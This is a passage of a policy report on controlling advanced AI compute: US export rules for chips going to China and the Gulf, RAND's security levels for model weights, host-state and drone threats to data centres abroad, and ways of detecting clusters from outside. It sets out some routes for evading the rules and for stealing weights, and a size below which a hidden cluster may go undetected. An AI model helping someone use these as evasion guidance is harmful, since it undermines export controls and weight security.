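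An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. BIS will judge applications case by case. TechCrunch calculated that the limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

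The limit is strict for training frontier models. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and over 50 years to match Grok 4's training compute. They could match DeepSeek-R1's in about five months, but anyone can already download that model.

BIS also dealt with some obvious ways round it:

- Connected sites that pool their work count as one, as they did not under Executive Order 14110.
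- A change of use after delivery counts as a new transfer. A data centre that bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company needs permission, even if it did not import them itself.
- Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese parties own or control any of them. If the centre refuses to provide this, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use, on the reading in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
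- The duty extends to indirect customers, such as a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. In response, Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, beyond the building and electricity approvals already required.

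A Chinese company could still rent slightly less than the limit at each of many unconnected sites. It couldn't train a model across those sites without linking them, but it could run many separate copies of a finished model, which is what a large cyber campaign would need. BIS also exempts computing power used exclusively for systems that recommend products or content, if somebody reports the arrangement. ByteDance might have a legitimate use for that exemption, but confirming that the chips do nothing else would require monitoring their workloads.

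The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill but the Senate has not, and BIS has now issued its rule without it. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule always covered Chinese companies that used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable. BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 rule, as it now interprets it, to report themselves. Many will be reluctant to do so because they believed they were acting lawfully. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, and the text could still change.

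The table summarises who needs a licence for advanced American chips in December 2026.

| Buyer or user | Licence needed? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government, including armed forces | No | Federal Register |
| G42 and Core42 in the UAE | No, until 6 April 2027 | Federal Register |
| Eight listed US companies in the UAE | No | Federal Register |
| MGX | Yes, with favourable review | Federal Register |
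| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Yes, and BIS can revoke it | EnterpriseAM |
| Buyers in Malaysia and four other added countries | Yes, unless American-owned | Holland & Knight |
| Buyers in China, up to H200 level | Yes, case by case | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Buyers in China, faster chips | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Foreign data centres renting more than about 750 H100s to Chinese companies | Yes, case by case | Holland & Knight |

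Nearly all of these restrictions concern Chinese users. They do not cover an Emirati ministry that trains a harmful model on its own chips, or a tenant from a country not under an arms embargo, unless BIS has separately barred that tenant or use. The new rule on data centres also requires an export or a transfer abroad. It therefore appears not to cover chips in Virginia that have never left the United States, even if the tenant is Chinese.

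### Customer checks and location trackers in Congress

The Cloud Security Act, the nearest recent substitute for the lapsed customer checks under Executive Order 14110, is much weaker. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the bill in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This could help an honest provider that notices something strange, but it would place no new duty on a provider that prefers not to know.

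Three other bills are closer to becoming law. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, the Chip Security Act would require location trackers on some chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills have a good chance, but they were not yet law in early December. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safety, put the chance of at least a couple of such measures passing as high as 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

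A tracker would help against smuggling because it would reveal that a chip sold to Singapore had ended up in Shenzhen. It would not help against remote rental, where the chip stays where the exporter declared it, and it would not reveal whether a host state was misusing chips it bought lawfully. If trackers become mandatory and remote rental remains easier, Chinese companies will have another reason to rent.

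### The case for and against computing power abroad

Supporters of exporting chips under licence assume that the Gulf states will build data centres anyway. If American companies supply and run them, the United States gains capacity it might not build as quickly at home, and it can refuse the next shipment if it dislikes what it learns. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is making itself "an integral part of America's global compute footprint". Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, argues that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security.

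Al Kaissi has an interest in the outcome because his company's supply of chips depends on that status. Soliman is also a director at McLarty Associates, a consultancy. The eight American companies on the exempt list want to build in the UAE, and Nvidia wants to sell to all of them. Few of the argument's loudest supporters would lose money if it succeeded, though these interests don't make it wrong.

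Critics think the assurances are too weak for the stakes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family. Another Abu Dhabi company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty in a $500 million deal, and Democratic lawmakers have asked whether this influenced the chip approvals. The payments give critics a reason to distrust a decision that BIS made without public consultation, though they do not prove that anyone bought a favour. Democrats also gain politically from raising the issue.

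The disagreement is largely about how much leverage a licence gives. Refusing new chips does not disable the ones already installed. If the UAE government seized the 200 MW cluster tomorrow, it would need three to five months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, and an export ban would hardly affect the work in that time. A ban would matter much more over several years, because the leading developers would move on to newer chips and far larger runs. Licensing is therefore a decent deterrent against a host that wants to stay near the frontier for a decade, but a much weaker one against a host that needs only one model or one short campaign.

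The Emirates also have leverage over the United States. Soliman doubts that a Democratic Congress would reverse the policy, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other. He means this as a reason for confidence, but it also supports the critics' point that the decision is hard to undo. Emirati officials know that a president who cut off Abu Dhabi would strand the investments of eight of America's largest technology companies. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres have given those companies another reason to want good relations with their hosts.

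Refusing to supply American chips would probably slow a frontier cluster in the Gulf for some years, whatever China offered. No rival yet matches Nvidia's newest chips for training, according to EnterpriseAM, and the American alternatives need the same approvals. The argument about Chinese suppliers is therefore weaker than its supporters suggest, at least for training, though a Gulf customer refused American chips might well use Chinese ones to run finished models.

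Licensing is useful against barred Chinese customers because BIS can define who they are and data centres can usually identify them. Against the host state, it depends on trust, and BIS has asked for little in return. BIS could use the 6 April 2027 deadline to hold G42 to the terms it already sets for sales to China: a list of remote users, a description of customer checks and limits on passing on model weights. If BIS renews G42's status without such terms, its export files will contain less information about who uses the chips in Abu Dhabi than about who uses licensed chips in China.

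## Theft, seizure and attack on clusters abroad

A US company could run a cluster in Abu Dhabi for approved tenants, obey every term of its licence, and still lose the models or the machines. Thieves could copy the weights, the host government could take control of the site, or a third country could bomb it. These dangers come from the cluster's surroundings rather than its owner, so building somewhere else might help, though how much varies greatly by threat.

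### Why thieves want the weights

A developer's spending on chips, data, experiments and staff produces a single file of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief who has this file needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, which the thief may be able to infer from the file. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training had reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training costs are higher now, and a thief also saves the months of experiments that come before a final training run.

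A developer whose model is stolen keeps its own copy and may not notice the theft. But it loses control over who uses the model and for what, because a thief doesn't have to keep the developer's safeguards.

A stolen model loses value within months as downloadable models catch up, but a thief who keeps access to the developer's systems can steal the next one.

Frontier models take up terabytes, so defenders can slow theft by limiting bandwidth. A 2-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but about six months at 1 megabit per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would hinder legitimate work.

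No such limit protects the know-how behind a model. RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on a valuable method. Much of this know-how is in the heads and messages of researchers who may never visit the cluster.

### RAND's five security levels

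RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribery to military takeover. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the resources of the attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | none set |
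| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual hackers, capable groups with other priorities | none set |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Intelligence services that can mount over 100 such operations a year | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | 8 |

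The experts largely agreed on the lower two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some believed SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The SL4 and SL5 rows are therefore informed judgments that nobody has been able to test in public.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from the leading AI companies, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

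That budget would cover about the cost of renting the chips for one Grok 4-sized training run. A state with chips and good researchers might therefore do better to train its own model than to attempt a theft on that scale. But RAND warns against pricing attacks this way, because states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, which makes each further theft much cheaper. A state that can't buy enough chips, or doesn't know the training methods, has more to gain from stealing.

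#### Where the developers are

There is little public information about the companies' own security levels. In *Security*, a conference talk given in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that a few had begun on SL4, and that some were far behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force and deals with the companies, but she stressed that this was her own estimate and that the companies don't publish such figures.

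Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now says its security must protect against insiders. It also recommends that the whole industry meet RAND's SL4 and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The recommendation doesn't mean that Anthropic has reached SL4. The SL5 Task Force's timetable suggests that SL5, the top level, is at least two years away for everyone.

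The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a security incident from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights. But a company can report only the intrusions it has noticed, and according to RAND, most intrusions by the most persistent and capable attackers go undiscovered for years.

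#### Whether thieves do better abroad

If most developers are between SL2 and SL4, a leading state that tries hard enough can probably steal weights from a cluster in any country. Location changes the odds of this kind of theft very little, because a hacker can reach a cluster in Texas over the same internet as one in Abu Dhabi.

Theft is a greater concern when the thief has physical access to the machines or is the host government. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, but adds that companies will find their weights significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. The hardware offers limited protection against such a host. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

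*AI Security Priorities* (2026) also argues that only a government has the powers and capabilities required for SL5, the highest level of security, including counterintelligence support against infiltration by other states. American agencies would provide that support in Texas, but unless the UAE let American officers do the work on its territory, a cluster in Abu Dhabi would depend on Emirati agencies, which are also among the possible thieves. A French or Brazilian company that trains its model in Texas faces the same difficulty with American agencies.

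### What a host government can do

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out the risks that come from the host itself. It is a scoping paper for a nine-month research project, so it mostly lists dangers and questions. It does not estimate how likely the dangers are or give any case of a host using its powers against an AI cluster. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the project. Google is among the companies that can take chips to the UAE without a licence, and it could gain from reassuring conclusions about sites abroad, though this paper offers few.

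A legal order is the least visible of these powers. Brookings notes that governments may be able to compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations, and that even close allies have laws and intelligence services whose aims differ from those of the United States. An order to hand over a copy of the weights would have the same result as a theft. If the order also barred the operator from disclosing it, the tenant might never find out.

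Some states have dealt with this problem by treaty. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. Jesse Marks, who heads the consultancy Rihla, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" to run sensitive work on another country's territory and keep it hidden from that country, because whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside. He was talking about Gulf states that want to store their data abroad, but an American developer in the Gulf would be asking for the same thing. The host of a 1 GW cluster would also have to give up access to one of the largest industrial sites in the country, whereas Luxembourg gave up access to some databases. Any agreement would protect the tenant only as long as the host kept to it.

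A host government also has power over the staff because it issues visas, runs the police and can put pressure on employees' families. RAND's list includes extortion and bribery. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people present whenever anyone enters the most sensitive areas, which makes it harder for one person under pressure to act alone. They leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help.

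A host government that seized a cluster would get the chips, but not necessarily usable model weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose a design in which a chip runs only approved software and decrypts the weights only inside itself. With these chips, if the owner kept the keys in another country, the government would get unreadable files and machines that were hard to reuse. Current chips fall short of that design, however, and a government that controlled the site would have plenty of time to work on them. It could probably put many of them to its own use.

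If the UAE seized a cluster, it would lose its supply of new chips and much of its standing as a safe place to invest, and it would damage its relations with the United States, whose forces it hosts. A seizure seems plausible only after a severe break with Washington or a change of rulers.

Threats would be easier for a host country than seizure. It could delay permits or hint at problems with the electricity supply until it got what it wanted in an unrelated dispute. Brookings compares this dependence on host countries to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but doubts that AI clusters will ever be so concentrated.

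So far the dependence on the UAE is small. OpenAI was to take 1 GW of the 5 GW campus, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that nobody had signed a lease by September 2026. That 1 GW would equal about 5 per cent of the capacity of the large sites on Epoch AI's list, and the first 200 MW about 1 per cent. Losing it would hardly weaken the United States, but it might set back a developer in the middle of a training run, particularly one with no spare machines elsewhere.

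### The strikes of March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. The next day Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. The Uptime Institute, an industry body quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, said it was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

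AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and networks. The design lets a region survive the loss of one zone. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE region. Payment companies, the ride-hailing firm Careem and several large Emirati banks reported disruption.

In April the war disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on 15 September AWS admitted it could not recover anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, many by using backups. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and did not promise an update on Bahrain before early 2027.

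Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked the Bahrain site because AWS ran work there for the US military. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said classified government work stays in the United States, but conceded the strikes might have affected some contractors' data. Outsiders could not check either account. When outsiders cannot tell civilian from military computing, an enemy can call any large data centre a military target, and the owner will struggle to prove otherwise.

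These were ordinary cloud data centres. A developer that lost a training cluster in the same way could resume the run on other machines from the last saved copy of the weights, provided it kept one elsewhere, but it could not quickly replace the chips. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt costs $30 billion, so 200 MW represents roughly $6 billion. Each backup copy of the weights would also have to be guarded.

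A strike endangers whoever relies on the cluster, but it doesn't fit the claim about dual use well, because the attacker gains no model and can't misuse the cluster. Thiergart argues that sabotage could be decisive once AI systems automate AI research, because a leader who lost weeks or months at that point might never catch up. This argument depends on the same forecast as Aschenbrenner's. If the race isn't that close, losing one cluster causes an expensive delay but doesn't decide the outcome.

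Location matters far more for attack than for theft. Iranian drones can reach Bahrain but not Indiana. Brookings points out that an attacker can shut down a large cluster without destroying the chips, by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. It also doubts that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences would reliably protect against sustained swarms of cheap drones. Even if a host country promises not to seize a cluster or demand its data, it can't guarantee that its neighbours won't attack the cluster.

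### The new plan for Stargate UAE

In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. It showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public at the time, but Iran evidently knew it. Two people confirmed the location in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published on 11 September, and placed it near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack in the war.

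Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. Four of them said that the ten-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering building some of the facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power were also under discussion. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, and G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

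The first gigawatt is to stay where it is, with some added protection. Reuters reported in September that the first 200 MW were due to start running before the end of 2026. El Colombiano's undated article *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes this part as almost finished and quotes an executive of a state AI company saying work "never stopped". Neither account mentions any chips running. The optimistic reports about construction and the gloomy ones about demand could both be accurate if the building is nearly complete but OpenAI has not signed a lease.

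Spreading out the remaining 4 GW would make each site a less valuable target, but the sites could still be dangerous. If the UAE built twenty 200 MW sites, each could still finish a training run the size of Grok 4's within months, and foreign governments would have twenty places to watch.

Training across the sites would be difficult, and good security would make it harder. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the machines that hold a protected model's weights must stay within a single facility. People must carry out any data too large for the facility's deliberately limited network connection on encrypted storage devices. They admit that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. The UAE may therefore have to choose between spreading its largest training runs across sites to protect them from missiles and keeping them in one facility to protect the weights from theft.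 Inference is easier to divide, but every site would then hold weights worth stealing.

Electricity is another weak point. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current demand. Moving the computers into mountains would leave the power stations and transmission lines in the open.

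### How protection hides a cluster

Most measures that protect a cluster also remove a source of information for outsiders. Thiergart and colleagues want shielding that stops radio signals from leaving the rooms, power equipment that keeps the supply line from revealing the computers' activity, and no windows unless safety codes require them. They also want no connection to outside networks, which would rule out sending live usage data to a foreign inspector. Building a cluster under rock hides the cooling equipment that analysts count in satellite pictures.

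Companies hide details of their security to avoid telling attackers too much about their protections. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has redactions in its public version partly for this reason. All full-time employees and the board can read the full text.

A government that planned to misuse a cluster would want many of the same features as one protecting a cluster from attack. Since March 2026, however, the UAE has had a strong innocent reason to build underground, so a tunnel entrance in Fujairah would be weak evidence of bad intent. The reported plan to put military data inside mountains is more troubling for neighbours, because the facilities they would most like to understand would be the hardest to observe.

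The draft standard lets visitors without clearance enter the most sensitive areas if they are constantly escorted and the operator records everything they do. An inspector could visit on those terms. But unlike overhead photography, which needs no permission, a visit would depend on the host and operator, who would decide whom to admit and what to show.

### Spies and insiders at home

American clusters face many of these dangers too, which is a strong reason not to treat location as decisive. Thiergart recalls that a Chinese engineer at Google left with more than 500 documents about chip design. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but agreed that insiders are a major source of risk. Moving every cluster to the US would not have prevented the theft or removed the insider risk. The US government can also issue legal orders and take control of sites on its own territory, which might reassure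 an American developer but not a foreign tenant.

For an American developer, moving a cluster from Abu Dhabi to Texas greatly reduces the danger from missiles and puts the site under its own government's power instead of a foreign government's. The move protects much less against hackers and dishonest employees. Location would matter more as developers approach SL4 and SL5, because attacks over the network should become harder, and physical access and the host state's power will account for more of the remaining risk.

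Brookings suggests asking which assets and which work can safely go to which countries. Judging by the evidence about theft, the age of the model may be a better guide than whether a site trains models or runs them. A site that serves the newest closed model to customers holds the same weights as the cluster that trained it, and needs the same protection. A site that runs only open-weight models has no secret weights to lose, although Iran could still bomb it and the host country could still take the chips.

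## Finding and measuring a cluster from outside

Foreign governments have no right to enter the clusters that worry them, but they can photograph a site, read its permits, talk to people who have worked there and count the chips the industry sells. These methods can show whether a cluster exists and roughly how large it is, and most of them need no consent from the host state.

### Satellite images

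AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands beside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI identifies data centres in satellite images by this equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation that brings in power from the grid. In China and the United Arab Emirates the substation is often indoors, so it isn't visible from above. The images need to show details as small as about 50 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and commercial ones cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

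To estimate a site's size, an analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures their fans. Epoch AI has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The rest is simple:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site implied almost exactly the same figure.

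Most estimates are less accurate than that. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 200 MW, the true value is usually between about 140 and 280 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch's analysts once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, and later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

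Converting a site's electrical power into computing capacity adds another source of error, because the analyst has to know or guess which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who looked at the same photographs but assumed chips as efficient as those at Stargate Abilene would get about 210,000 H100-equivalents.

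Satellites are better at following construction than at monitoring a finished site, which changes little on the outside. Cooling equipment shows only how much power a site could use. The sites on Epoch's list typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, and a new building may stand empty for months. Thermal images could help show actual use. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across, and the Federation of American Scientists expects such images to show warm roofs, chillers and substations. It recommends research on the method, because how well it works is still uncertain.

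Measuring a site is also much easier than finding one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably pick out even very large data centres without a lead, because the buildings look too ordinary. Epoch AI usually starts with a lead. For example, The New York Times alerted it to Amazon's sites in Mississippi. Epoch's analysts then searched pictures of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

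### Electricity records, permits and company papers

A cluster uses a lot of electricity day and night, whereas demand from most commercial buildings falls in the evening. With a utility's records, an analyst can list the customers whose demand is high and steady and see how much each one uses. These figures are accurate, but some of the customers may not be data centres. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand, and the United States has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW. The records also belong to the utility, which in the Gulf is usually owned by the state.

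Sometimes a utility publishes enough to estimate a cluster's power supply. In Memphis, the local utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW at Colossus and had asked for 150 MW more. The Federation of American Scientists had a satellite picture consistent with this announcement, showing a third substation about as large as the one built for most of the first 150 MW.

Permits list the number and size of a site's backup generators, because diesel engines pollute the air and local authorities have to approve them. The generators' combined capacity gives an estimate of the site's peak power demand. According to Epoch AI, this estimate is increasingly too low for the largest AI sites, because their owners no longer install enough generators to cover the full demand. Permit applications for gas turbines often also include blueprints and the owner's name.

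Searching for a developer's name may not help much. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, explains in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that developers in the United States hide behind holding companies for as long as possible. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. Many other countries don't publish permits online. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters up to 2030 because it had too little information.

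Company announcements are the easiest source to find but the least reliable about dates. Khazna, the developer of the Ajman data centre in the UAE, said in October 2024 that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Six months later, it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

Analysts therefore compare as many sources as they can. Epoch AI had six for Stargate Abilene, including the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. Estimates from these sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Few sites outside the United States have that much documentation.

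### Human sources

Employees, builders, suppliers and former staff can reveal a site that satellites have missed. They are also the only source here that might reveal what a cluster is for, because an engineer may have seen its job schedule.

Nobody has published an error rate for human sources, but estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how uncertain they are. Reporters from the New York Times found nearly 100 shops in China that claimed to sell restricted chips, and spoke to 11 of them. Sellers may exaggerate, and reporters meet only those who want to be found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines such reports to estimate the number of sellers and the volume each one handles. It estimates that about 700,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

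### How small a site can be before outsiders miss it

All of these methods get worse as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory (2026), tries to establish where they stop working. The paper considers treaties that would limit AI development. Inspectors under such a treaty would have to keep declared clusters within the rules, track new chips from the factory, and find undeclared clusters. The paper concludes that the search for undeclared clusters would fail first as sites shrank, because in the other two tasks somebody already knows where the chips are.

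By one estimate, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 MW and is mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide it. Smaller sites quickly become harder to detect.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What it resembles | Data centres worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Little else on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
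| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A 10 MW cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container. The counts in the last column come from a 2023 survey by Pilz and Heim, who thought their figure for large sites was probably too low.

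The main test of the 10 MW figure is a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. This is weak evidence. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Even a program that found half of all small sites would miss all four about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten give neither the number of larger sites in the sample nor the number of ordinary buildings that the program mistook for data centres. The second number matters a great deal to anyone searching a whole country, because they would have to check every false alarm.

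Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis. They point out that the analysis shows detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Agencies can also place sensors near a suspected site to pick up vibration, noise or radio emissions. The sensors help most with underground sites, but they can only confirm a suspicion, because someone has to know where to put them.

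The 10 MW limit is a limit on heat. 10 MW of IT power supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those at Abilene, but fewer than 5,000 with Huawei's chips at Horinger. A country with more efficient chips can therefore fit more computing power into a building that satellites may miss.

The risk from an overlooked site depends on its use. A site small enough to be overlooked would need years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, unless its developers had much more efficient methods, but it could run well over 100,000 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, about 750 H100s, is far too low for satellites to check.

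Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site as large as 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out a hidden one.

### Counting the world's chips

Another approach starts with the chipmakers. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and most of them publish their revenue. Dividing revenue by price gives the number of chips sold, and company accounts, analysts' reports and spending on equipment show who bought them. Nvidia, for example, told investors that about half of its data-centre revenue in recent years came from its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines such evidence to estimate how many chips each owner has, and gives a range for each estimate.

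The range of an outside estimate depends mostly on how much the owner publishes. CoreWeave, a listed company that rents out chips, reports its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, plus or minus 3 per cent. The range is far wider for smuggled chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's accounts to ask how large a hidden cluster could be. They start from 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" worldwide. These are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a named company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a group, and 3.36 million to other owners, some known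 and some unknown.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. An unknown owner could not have a cluster with more chips than are missing, so this remainder limits how large such a cluster could be. The limit is rough, because the million is their judgment and not a count, and it is very high, at roughly the size of Colossus 2.

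The remainder isn't evidence that a hidden cluster exists. A thousand companies with a thousand chips each would leave the same gap in the accounts as one secret cluster of a million. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the Nvidia computing power it hasn't assigned to an owner. Tesla alone has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. The remainder also includes chips that are in transit or waiting for a building, because sellers record a sale when they deliver to a server maker, and installation can take months more.

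A more serious weakness of the ceiling is that it covers only chips without a known owner, and chips with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. When Epoch AI had traced 78 per cent of the world's AI computing power to named companies, it had located only about 15 per cent at identified sites. A state that worked with one of its own large companies could put that company's chips in an unannounced building without adding to the number with no known owner. In China, where Epoch AI doesn't divide the total among owners, the ceiling is of little use for estimating what the government could have assembled.

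Chip accounts can also reveal that particular chips are missing. According to Epoch AI's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own check of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. Customs records also differ. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, and trade figures can't support a much stronger conclusion.

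#### What has changed since

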